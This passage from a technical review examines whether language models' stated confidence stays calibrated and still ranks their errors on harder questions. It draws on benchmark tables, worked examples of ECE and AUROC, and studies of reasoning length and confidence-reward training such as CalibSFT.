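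Adding answer options can also improve calibration, even though it makes guessing harder. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, found this when they tested 29 language models on facts with a fixed list of possible answers. Most of the models were overconfident. If confidence is an option's share of the total probability across the list, each added option reduces it, which may explain the improvement.

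### Worse calibration on easy questions

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, reports that large models tuned on human feedback can become worse calibrated on easier questions. The study tested nine models on SimpleQA (hard), FaVIQ (moderate) and TriviaQA (easy). The models answered freely in one condition and chose from the right answer and three plausible wrong ones in the other. They stated a confidence from 0 to 100 each time.

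When the models answered freely, ECE fell from SimpleQA to FaVIQ and again to TriviaQA for all nine. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by ECE in points:

| Model | SimpleQA | FaVIQ | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1%, 45.0 | 56.2%, 31.5 | 89.7%, 7.1 | 95.6%, 8.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4%, 61.2 | 54.8%, 35.7 | 90.4%, 2.5 | 95.4%, 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5%, 75.0 | 47.2%, 42.6 | 81.1%, 10.4 | 87.8%, 6.5 |
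| Llama 3 70B | 12.7%, 76.0 | 45.0%, 46.3 | 82.9%, 7.0 | 91.4%, 2.6 |

The last column shows an exception, where adding answer options made TriviaQA even easier but ECE rose for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence.

Overconfidence can't fully explain GPT-4o's ECE of 8.3 points. The model gets 95.55% of questions right, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 4.45 points. At least 3.85 points must come from underconfidence. For GPT-4 Turbo, the same calculation doesn't show whether the error is mostly overconfidence or underconfidence, because overconfidence could account for nearly all of its 4.8 points.

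The prompt may have caused some of the underconfidence. Its examples gave confidence scores of 91 for Paris as the capital of France and 87 for Oregon as the state between Washington and California. A note in the prompt labeled the 87 "maximum confidence". A model that copied these numbers would be underconfident on questions it almost always got right. GPT-4o's result then fits the hard-easy effect.

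Within SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 44% of the questions about places right, but only 29% of those about people. Its ECE was 35 points on places and 51 on people. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 79% on places and 80% on people. OpenAI collected questions for SimpleQA that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, which probably inflates the GPT-4 models' errors, as on HLE, but doesn't explain why their confidence failed to fall with their accuracy.

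### Newer models and the choice to decline

The models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026. For newer ones, the best evidence on hard factual questions comes from whether they answer or decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Subtracting the net score from accuracy therefore gives the percentage of wrong answers. The first two rows below use an earlier set of questions:

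| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one. But it declined or got partly right the same share of questions as Fable 5.1, so its share of wrong answers fell by as much as its share of right answers rose. This fits Yona and colleagues' argument that models have improved mainly by learning more facts, and less by recognising which facts they lack. The evidence is limited because the newer version of the test removed questions that had become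 too easy.

Other models decline far more often when they don't know. Two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions they failed to answer correctly. A model can achieve a low rate by judging well which of its answers are likely to be wrong, or by declining almost every question it is uncertain about, including some it would have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis earlier recorded a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

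A model that declines to answer when it is unsure can withhold many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, and found that cutting this to 5% means withholding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85. In tests of factual questions published in 2024 and 2025, AUROC was usually between 0.70 and 0.85. Stated confidence may still be more useful here than on reasoning tasks, since Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Confidence* that it predicted failure comparatively well on recall.

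There is strong evidence that the older models become more overconfident on rarer facts in free recall. It is unclear whether the newest models still do, because a model's decision to decline a question doesn't show how confident it was in the answers it gave. Questions that combine a familiar name with an obscure detail may be the most misleading. For the basketball players, fame raised confidence more reliably than it raised accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about the exact words of famous books.

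## Telling a worse calibration curve from a worse error ranking

On harder mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's calibration got worse but its error ranking didn't. On the questions about basketball players, both got worse for three other models. The calibration curve alone can't distinguish these cases, because in both, answers given at 90% confidence are right less often on harder questions. The difference matters because rescaling a model's confidences can repair the curve but can't improve the ranking.

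### What a lower success rate does by itself

Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right. Let f(c) be the share of its right answers that have confidence c, and g(c) the share of its wrong answers that have confidence c. Bayes' rule gives the accuracy at that confidence, which is one point on the calibration curve:

accuracy at c = a·f(c) / [a·f(c) + (1 − a)·g(c)]

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

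odds at c = [a / (1 − a)] × [f(c) / g(c)]

The term a / (1 − a) depends only on the model's accuracy, and f(c) / g(c) only on how its confidence is distributed among right answers and among wrong ones. If the questions get harder while f and g stay the same, the odds that an answer is correct fall by the same factor at every confidence level.

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 95%, 80% or 50%. Among its right answers, 70% are given at 95% confidence, 20% at 80% and 10% at 50%. Among its wrong answers, the corresponding shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. If the model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, it gives 560 right answers and 40 wrong ones at 95% confidence, so 93% of the answers at that level are right. If it gets only 30% right and the shares stay the same, it gives 210 right answers and 140 wrong ones at that level, so accuracy there drops to 60%.

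AUROC doesn't change, because it compares a random right answer with a random wrong one, however many there are of each. A right answer at 95% beats the 80% of wrong answers with lower confidence and ties with the other 20%. Adding up all three levels gives

AUROC = 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2/2) + 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.3/2) + 0.1 × (0.5/2) = 0.785

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, confirmed this with real answers from ten open models, which did much better in English than in 16 African languages. Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until English accuracy matched the African level, and an AUROC gap of 0.22 remained between English and the African languages.

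Now suppose that wrong answers to hard questions also become more confident, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the shares for right answers stay the same. AUROC falls to 0.605:

| | 80% accuracy | 30% accuracy, same shares | 30% accuracy, wrong answers more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 95% confidence | 93% | 60% | 38% |
| Right at 80% confidence | 73% | 22% | 22% |
| Right at 50% confidence | 44% | 8% | 18% |
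| Mean confidence | 84% | 74% | 83% |
| Overconfidence | +4 | +44 | +53 |
| AUROC | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.605 |

Most of the overconfidence on the hard questions comes from the lower success rate. The weaker ranking adds only about 9 points, but it makes the confidences much less useful for finding mistakes.

The same reasoning gives another explanation for the hard-easy effect. If right answers have a mean confidence of R and wrong answers a mean of W, then

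mean confidence = W + (R − W) × a

Confidence is again a straight line against accuracy, with a slope of R − W. In the example, R is 87.5% and W is 68%, so the slope is about 0.2, and overconfidence grows by about 0.8 points for every point of accuracy lost. With fixed shares, this growth disappears only if every right answer gets 100% confidence and every wrong answer gets 0%. Even perfect ranking doesn't prevent it. The earlier example, with 99% confidence on right answers and 98% on wrong ones, had a perfect AUROC but a slope of only 0.01.

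Keeping the top of the calibration curve in place would take a much better error ranking. When overall accuracy is 30%, answers at 95% confidence would stay right 93% of the time only if about 2% of wrong answers had that confidence, instead of 20%. This assumes that right answers are spread across confidence levels as before.

Anyone with marked answers to both easy and hard questions can check the odds formula against them. They multiply the odds at each confidence level on the easy questions by the factor by which a / (1 − a) changed, then compare this forecast with the curve on the hard questions. In the example, the forecast is 60%, 22% and 8%. If the real figures are 38%, 22% and 18%, the curve has become flatter as well as lower, so the shares must have changed.

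A failed forecast doesn't prove that the ranking is worse, because a model that sensibly lowered all its confidences on hard questions would also miss the forecast. Mean confidence doesn't prove it either. If it stays at 83% while accuracy drops by 50 points, the model may have become more confident in its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Determining whether the ranking is worse requires a measure of ranking, such as AUROC.

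### Why AUROC also needs care

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, even when one answers an easy question and the other a hard one. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. It states 90% confidence on every easy question and 60% on every hard one, so within each group its confidence is useless for finding mistakes:

| Pairs of one right and one wrong answer | Number of pairs | AUROC |
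|---|---|---|
| Both from easy questions | 900 | 0.50 |
| Both from hard questions | 2,100 | 0.50 |
| One from each group | 6,600 | 0.95 |
| All pairs | 9,600 | 0.81 |

A test on all 200 questions gives an AUROC of 0.81, entirely because the model's confidence is higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones. A test on the hard questions alone gives 0.50. A researcher comparing the two results might conclude that the ranking had collapsed on hard questions, although the model behaved the same way in both tests.

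Pooling can also lower AUROC, if a model is more confident on the harder group, as GPT-4o was on SimpleQA compared with Natural Questions.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found signs of the pooling effect in tests of 12 models on eight subject areas. AUROC was higher in areas where a model's accuracy varied more from task to task. The correlation between AUROC and this variation ranged from 0.47 to 0.54 across confidence and three related self-ratings.

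Hard questions also make AUROC less precise, because there are few right answers to compare with the wrong ones. With 30 right answers out of 100 and a true AUROC of 0.785, the Hanley–McNeil approximation gives a standard error of 0.05. With only three right answers, the standard error is 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from just below chance (0.5) to the maximum (1). A large test doesn't always solve this. In tests by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 20 of 500 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam right. An AUROC of 0.60 on those questions would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.73. Very easy tests have the same problem, because they produce few wrong answers.

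Researchers should group questions by difficulty, measured independently of the answers being tested, and calculate AUROC within each group. This way, they compare right and wrong answers only on similarly difficult questions. They can then average the results across groups. They should also report a confidence interval for each group, calculated by resampling whole questions because repeated attempts at the same question aren't independent.

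This comparison gives a model little credit for recognising hard questions, so it mainly tests whether the model's confidence carries information about the individual answer. The earlier comparison of attempts at equally difficult questions showed that it can.

Ranking can also be tested without confidence numbers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) did this by showing a model two questions and asking which one it was more likely to answer correctly. Among pairs where the model got exactly one question right, the share in which it picked that question plays the same role as AUROC. This avoids the ties that arise when a model states 90% for nearly everything. But the two methods may not measure the same ability. Training a model to state better confidences didn't reliably improve its choices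 between questions, and training on the choices didn't reliably improve its stated confidences.

### Twelve models on standard and hard tasks

Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured both faults across 38 tasks, including programming, science, languages and moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10. Three concerned its competence (effort, understanding and ability), and three others were pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals. The model always rated its confidence last, so that this rating couldn't influence the others.

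The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities. A rating of 8 becomes 0.78 if the model used the whole scale. The confidence gap below is the rescaled confidence minus accuracy, in points. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that grows as success rates differ more between confidence levels, is also for the confidence rating:

| Model | Gap, standard tasks | Gap, hard tasks | Resolution, standard tasks | Resolution, hard tasks |
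|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | +10.8 | +37.2 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | +19.6 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +15.7 | +33.1 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +10.2 | +34.0 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +25.2 | +49.2 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | +16.5 | +33.6 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 30B, instruct | +16.8 | +56.6 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +17.4 | +42.0 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
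| Phi-4 14B | +35.6 | +52.1 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | +22.3 | +34.7 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruct | +40.8 | +62.9 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +37.0 | +53.4 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The gap rose by 12 to 40 points for all 12 models. Claude was slightly underconfident on the standard tasks and overconfident by about 20 points on the hard ones.

Resolution depends on the success rate as well as on how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. In the worked example, it rises from 0.035 to 0.052 when accuracy falls from 80% to 30% and the ranking stays the same. The rise in resolution for ten of the models therefore doesn't by itself show that their confidence separated right from wrong answers better on hard tasks.

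The standard and hard sets contain different tasks, so they differ in more than difficulty. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection that includes proverb translation, chess puzzles and recalling chemical elements. The hard tasks included competitive programming, questions in Yoruba and Wolof, and Humanity's Last Exam. That exam inflates overconfidence because its questions were chosen from ones that models had failed. The "standard" and "hard" labels are also only roughly accurate. Average accuracy was 24% on the standard chess task and 4% on a standard task about pronouncing Japanese characters, while Gemini got 81% right on one of the hard multilingual tasks.

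To study ranking, the researchers used each model's measured accuracy on each task instead of the two labels. They calculated an AUROC for every combination of model and task, then tested whether it depended on accuracy, controlling for task type and differences between models. They repeated this with five ways of classifying the tasks, and accuracy never had a statistically significant effect. Even the largest estimate implies that AUROC falls by only about 0.02 when accuracy falls by 50 points, whereas more confident wrong answers lowered it by 0.18 in the worked example.

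For each model and task, the researchers used whichever of the seven ratings best predicted failure, so that result doesn't apply to confidence alone. Picking the highest of seven noisy estimates pushes AUROC up, especially on tasks with few right or few wrong answers. This could hide some real decline on the hardest tasks.

The type of task mattered more than difficulty. AUROC was about 0.13 higher on recall than on common-sense reasoning. When the researchers excluded the three recall tasks, difficulty did have a significant effect, and failures were easier to predict on easier reasoning tasks. The kind of reasoning made no difference. The only hard recall task, the factual questions of AA-Omniscience, may have masked the effect of difficulty because models ranked their answers well there despite making many mistakes. This would fit the earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ranking improved on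 questions about less famous relatives.

A further test measured whether confidence carried information beyond a question's apparent difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the 12 models, rated how hard each question would be for a language model. With this rating accounted for, confidence still helped predict correctness in most models on the standard tasks, but in only six of the 12 on the hard tasks. One model's rating is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but the result suggests that on hard tasks some models' confidence reflects little more than how difficult the question looks.

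Part of the weakness comes from the confidence scale. The models rated their confidence 10 out of 10 in 37% of cases, which created many ties, but reported the lowest possible effort in only 6%. If high effort is treated as a warning of failure, effort ratings were less overoptimistic than confidence ratings for all 12 models on the hard tasks. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC on those tasks by an average of 0.07 for proprietary models and 0.09 for open ones. For some models, other ratings therefore gave more information about mistakes than confidence did.

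A model may also fail to act on a useful ranking. In a separate experiment, models could rate their confidence before answering and then decline the question. Gemini declined fewer than 1% of the AA-Omniscience questions, although it got 43% wrong when it had to answer them all. Yet across the hard tasks, adding its answers from most to least confident gave an average accuracy of 66%, compared with about 52% in random order. Some of that advantage probably came from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

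### Token-level confidence on questions sorted by difficulty

Grimbly kept the kind of question constant. The main test used 500 four-option MMLU questions in five subjects and human translations of them into 16 African languages. Most analyses covered seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The study measured difficulty by the error rates of more than 5,000 other models on the English questions.

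In English, the average AUROC was 0.82 on all questions and 0.54 on the hardest tenth. On the harder half it was about 0.68, calculated by adding the published gap between English and the African languages to the African average of 0.60. When difficulty is scored by the errors of the other models in the study, the figure is about 0.66. Confidence therefore still ranked correct answers above wrong ones much better than chance on the harder half, and fell close to chance only on the hardest questions. The result for the hardest tenth is also uncertain, because it contains only about 50 questions.

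Calibration also worsened when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, choosing them so that accuracy fell from 69% to the African average of about 35%. The published differences imply an ECE of about 52 points on these questions, compared with 24 on the full set, and an AUROC of about 0.58. The AUROC of verbalized confidence fell similarly, from 0.71 on all English questions to about 0.57 on the hardest ones.

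Part of the fall in AUROC comes from narrowing the range of difficulty, as in the example with 200 questions. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the rest. The full group of ten models averaged 31% accuracy on the hardest tenth of questions. If a model either knows the answer or picks one of four options at random, this means it knows 8% of the answers and guesses another 23% correctly. Nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a model that always recognised when it was guessing would reach an AUROC of only about 0.63. Real models often favour a particular wrong option, so 0.63 is only a rough limit, but it makes 0.54 less surprising.

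The translated questions help separate these effects from a real loss of ranking. Grimbly divided the questions into ten groups by English difficulty and calculated AUROC within each group for both languages. The models answered less accurately in the African languages in almost every group. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap between English and the African languages remained, depending on the difficulty score and on how much weight each group received. The gap should have nearly vanished if it came mainly from a different mix of difficulty.

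Across models and groups, the AUROC gap was larger where the accuracy gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.86, so ranking was worse where the models were less accurate, even among questions of similar English difficulty. Difficulty may have caused the decline, or the models' confidence may work less well in African languages. Grimbly concludes that the data can't separate the two explanations. Lucky guesses would also lower AUROC most where accuracy is closest to chance.

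Machine translation gives a more direct test. When the researcher translated the African-language questions back into English, accuracy rose by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06 for the eight models below 32 billion parameters. The subject matter and answer options stayed the same, so making the questions easier to understand improved both accuracy and ranking.

The study also shows why the two faults need different remedies. Refitting the confidence scale separately for each model and language cut ECE on the African questions from 43 points to about 5 but left AUROC unchanged. Before refitting, a model that had to keep its error rate at the English level could answer only 7.6% of the African questions. Refitting didn't raise that share. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to 51%.

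### Verbalized confidence and sampling agreement by subject

Del and colleagues measured AUROC for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They drew up to eight samples per question for each estimate. Verbalized confidence was the average over the samples that gave the most common answer, and the combined score was a simple average of verbalized confidence and sampling agreement:

| Subject area | Verbalized, one sample | Verbalized, eight samples | Agreement, two samples | Agreement, eight samples | Combined, two samples |
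|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining the two signals with two samples worked better than using either one with eight, so the signals must contain partly different information about mistakes. The gain was largest in mathematics. Del and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train reasoning models most heavily on mathematical problems.

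Harder tests didn't consistently have lower AUROCs. With one sample, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.746 on both the expert-level questions of GPQA Diamond and the physics questions of MMLU-Pro, but only 0.687 on the much easier GSM8K. The law questions had the lowest AUROC, at 0.574, and the business questions had one of the highest, at 0.792, although both sets came from the same exam.

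Which test has the better ranking can depend on the confidence signal. On the AIME, verbalized confidence from one sample had an AUROC of 0.664, slightly below its GSM8K result. Agreement across eight samples had an AUROC of 0.900 on the AIME and 0.707 on GSM8K. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.597 on GSM8K, probably because the model made the same few mistakes every time.

The AIME figures are very uncertain because they come from only 60 problems. For gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC of verbalized confidence was 0.576 with a standard deviation of 0.21. That standard deviation reflects only the variation between samples for the same problems, so a different set of 60 problems could change the result even more. The wording of the prompt also affects AUROC. In a comparison of prompts, simply asking for a confidence gave an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics, and asking the model to reflect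 on its certainty gave 0.69. That difference is about as large as some of the differences between subject areas.

Del and colleagues show that error ranking depends strongly on the subject and the signal. They didn't measure calibration, and because their tasks mix easy and hard questions, their results don't show whether error ranking gets worse as questions within a subject get harder.

### Findings by type of question

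In the table, "curve worse" means confidence was further from accuracy on the harder questions, and "ranking worse" means confidence separated right from wrong answers less well. Where a study didn't measure one of the two, that result is undecided.

| Questions and source | Calibration on harder questions | Error ranking on harder questions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at death, Michael and colleagues | From 11.5 points underconfident to 24.6 overconfident | Not measured | Curve worse, ranking undecided |
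| Competition mathematics, three studies of Qwen3-8B | ECE rose about sixfold or more | No steady fall in verbalized AUROC | Curve worse |
| Less famous relatives, Ni and colleagues (2024) | Overconfidence rose by 11 to 16 points | AUROC rose | Curve worse, ranking better |
| Basketball players compared with songs, Ni and colleagues (2025) | Overconfidence rose | Correct classification fell from 82–85% to 63–70% | Both worse |
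| Expert exam compared with school problems, Han and colleagues | Error rose for all four OpenAI models, partly through selection | AUROC not measured | Curve worse, ranking undecided |
| All 38 tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Gap rose for all 12 models | No significant effect of difficulty on the best self-rating | Curve worse |
| Reasoning tasks only, Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Not measured separately | Failures harder to predict on harder tasks | Ranking worse, curve undecided |
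| English MMLU questions, Grimbly | ECE rose from 24 to about 52 points | AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.58, partly through a narrower range of difficulty | Both worse |
| Mathematics, science and humanities, Del and colleagues | Not measured | No steady pattern across tests | Undecided |
| Open conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues | Forecasts 51 points too high, with no easier set to compare | AUROC of 0.714, with an interval that includes chance | Undecided |

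## Why stated confidence stays high, and how far training lowers it

In most of these comparisons, calibration got worse on harder questions because accuracy fell much more than confidence did. A model's confidence can stay high because the model rarely states low numbers, because it doesn't detect that a question is hard, or because its reasoning has made a wrong answer look well supported. Researchers have trained models to state better-calibrated confidence, with large gains on questions like those in the training data and smaller gains on others.

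### A small stock of high numbers

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small open models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, so their mean confidence must have been at least 87%. Most of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave more than 500 answers and never stated a confidence below 50%.

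If a model states only 90%, 95% or 100% confidence, its mean confidence can fall by at most 10 percentage points between the easiest questions and the hardest, however far its accuracy falls.

The few numbers still carried some information. Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.50 between question difficulty and confidence averaged over the seven models. The positive sign suggests that "difficulty" means the share of test-takers who answer correctly, as is usual in test theory, so confidence was higher on easier questions. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it can pick up a slight drop from 100% to 95% that hardly changes the mean. For individual models, AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68. Cacioli concludes that the models hold information about difficulty that is mostly lost when they state a number. The earlier experiment by Fan and colleagues supports this, since averaging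 over the digits Qwen3-8B could have written gave a much better ranking than the number it wrote.

Cacioli also tried ten confidence levels described in words instead of numbers, but that prompt disrupted the task. Five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, so the experiment can't show whether words would have led the models to use a wider range of confidence levels.

Larger models show the same pattern less strongly. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B mostly stated confidence values such as 85%, 90% and 95% before extra training.

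### Weak judgment of difficulty

A wider range of numbers would help only if models could tell which questions deserve the low ones. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested this with 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics and 38 models. In a separate session, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings covered the whole scale, with a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so there was no crowding at one end. Their correlation with accuracy was still only −0.185:

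| Difficulty rating | Accuracy | Never solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models rated many of the hardest problems as hard, but their ratings barely distinguished between the others. Average accuracy on individual problems ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%, and the ratings accounted for only about 3% of this variation (a correlation of −0.185).

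The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. The correlation pools models that may use the scale differently, and a model might rate how hard a problem would be for a student instead of for itself.

A model with only a weak clue to difficulty should keep its confidence near its average success rate, which was about 60% here. This is the regression to the mean described earlier. Poor judgment of difficulty can therefore explain why confidence changes too little between easy and hard questions, but not why it starts at 95%.

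Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. Accuracy fell 12.3 points, yet the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on average. The change in ratings could be chance (p = 0.071), but there is no sign that the ratings reflected the added difficulty. Accuracy fell 17.6 points on the problems the models had rated easiest and 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of that gap arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it.

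### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Reasoning models can work on a question for longer, which gives them more chances to find a mistake but also more time to justify it. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning in two models from early 2025, running o3-mini at its low, medium and high settings and giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet token budgets estimated to match. The models answered questions from five benchmarks and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

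On GPQA, moving from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across the two models and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence rose by about 5 points, about half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, the extra reasoning raised accuracy only slightly and raised ECE by much more.

Mei and colleagues then looked at the questions that a model had answered wrongly at all three settings. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals mean confidence. From the low setting to the high one, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, which means both models became more confident in their wrong answers. The selection can't explain the rise, because it required a wrong answer at every setting.

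More reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration when averaged over all the questions. The harm is limited to mistakes that the extra reasoning doesn't fix, and these are more common on hard questions.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of how this happens. The model gpt-oss-20b first expressed doubt on a factual question, then invented details that supported its first guess, and finally gave a wrong answer with confidence. With more reasoning, wrong answers tended to appear earlier in the text and recur more often.

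*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) turns this into a simple theory. A model picks a first hypothesis, and each later step depends on what it has already written, so the steps tend to support that hypothesis. If stated confidence rises with that support, longer reasoning raises confidence without changing the chance that the answer is right. This conclusion assumes the model never abandons its first hypothesis, so it fits questions about rare facts, which a model can't work out, better than GPQA, where longer reasoning corrected many answers.

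The largest increases appear in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), where Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict how confident experts were in scientific statements, a task that doesn't measure right and wrong answers in the usual way. On statements from climate reports, its overestimate of their confidence grew from 6 to 21.3 points as the reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens.

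*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several correct solutions, where models that reasoned longer were less confident and better calibrated. As the tasks became more complex, models that reasoned briefly stayed confident while finding a smaller share of the solutions, but models that reasoned at length lowered their confidence. Further reasoning on such tasks can turn up a solution the model had missed, which is direct evidence that its first list was incomplete.

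Cacioli found that one small reasoning model was less confident after longer reasoning, with a correlation of −0.36 after controlling for difficulty. The correlation is across different questions, and a model may write more when it is struggling. Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on the same questions, so their result is better evidence of how longer reasoning affects confidence.

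They also gave the finished reasoning to a fresh session of the model and told it to find flaws in the reasoning and state a new confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Why reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to say "30%"

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses to a question, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like the better ones. To train confidence this way, researchers can base part of the reward on the Brier score. A method called RLCR uses

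reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% and −0.09 at 30%. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest when the model states exactly p.

The reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence is right, but a model can learn only from confidence levels it has tried. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* argues that this is why overconfidence survives training. Before training, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each stated confidence below 50% less than 5% of the time, and their confidence was mostly high even when their answers were wrong.

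The researchers prove a limit on how strongly the reward can change the model's tendency to state a particular confidence. For any answer, the push on confidence value i satisfies

|push on value i| ≤ πᵢ × Δ

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that value and Δ is the difference in average reward between the best and worst values, which is at most 1. A value that the model states 1% of the time can therefore receive a push of at most 0.01, however good it would be.

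Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. The average penalty is 0.57 for stating 90% and 0.21 for stating 30%, so switching would greatly reduce the penalty. But training's push towards 30% is only about 0.0036. If the model already stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong. The push away from 90% is equally weak, because any probability taken from 90% has to move to 30%. The model may also not state 30% at all when training on a question. With eight responses per question, as in these experiments, the chance that at least one states 30% is about 8%.

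The bound slows learning but doesn't prevent it, because each small gain makes the low number more common and strengthens the next update. However, training stopped after 160 steps. At that point, three values made up 68% of Qwen3-8B's stated confidences, on average across the mathematics benchmarks.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the same reward, which it writes in expanded form as 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. Training lowered the models' stated confidence mainly on wrong answers, although some mistakes on Natural Questions, the hardest case, kept moderate confidence. The paper concludes that the model already had a signal of its likely errors and that training improved how it turned this signal into a number. The two accounts are compatible if the signal exists but the model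 initially uses too few different numbers to express it.

### Teaching low numbers before the rewards begin

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prepared examples before reinforcement learning starts. For each mathematics problem, the researchers sampled 50 responses and calculated the success rate q. They then replaced the confidence in each response with

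target = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × z

If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a confidence target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The average target is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which matches the success rate. Because the two targets differ by 50 points, the model also learns to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

Most raw confidence targets were exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solved many problems every time or never. The researchers therefore used the same number of examples for each of 100 confidence values. They trained the model on the confidence targets from all responses, but on the reasoning and answers only from correct ones, so it could learn to state low confidence without also learning bad mathematics.

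The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics benchmarks, the subject of the training, and eight benchmarks of other kinds, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. ECE is in points:

| Training | Pass rate, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Pass rate, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 34.36 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 46.94 | 0.657 |
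| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 31.52 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 51.52 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 14.23 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 25.49 | 0.612 |
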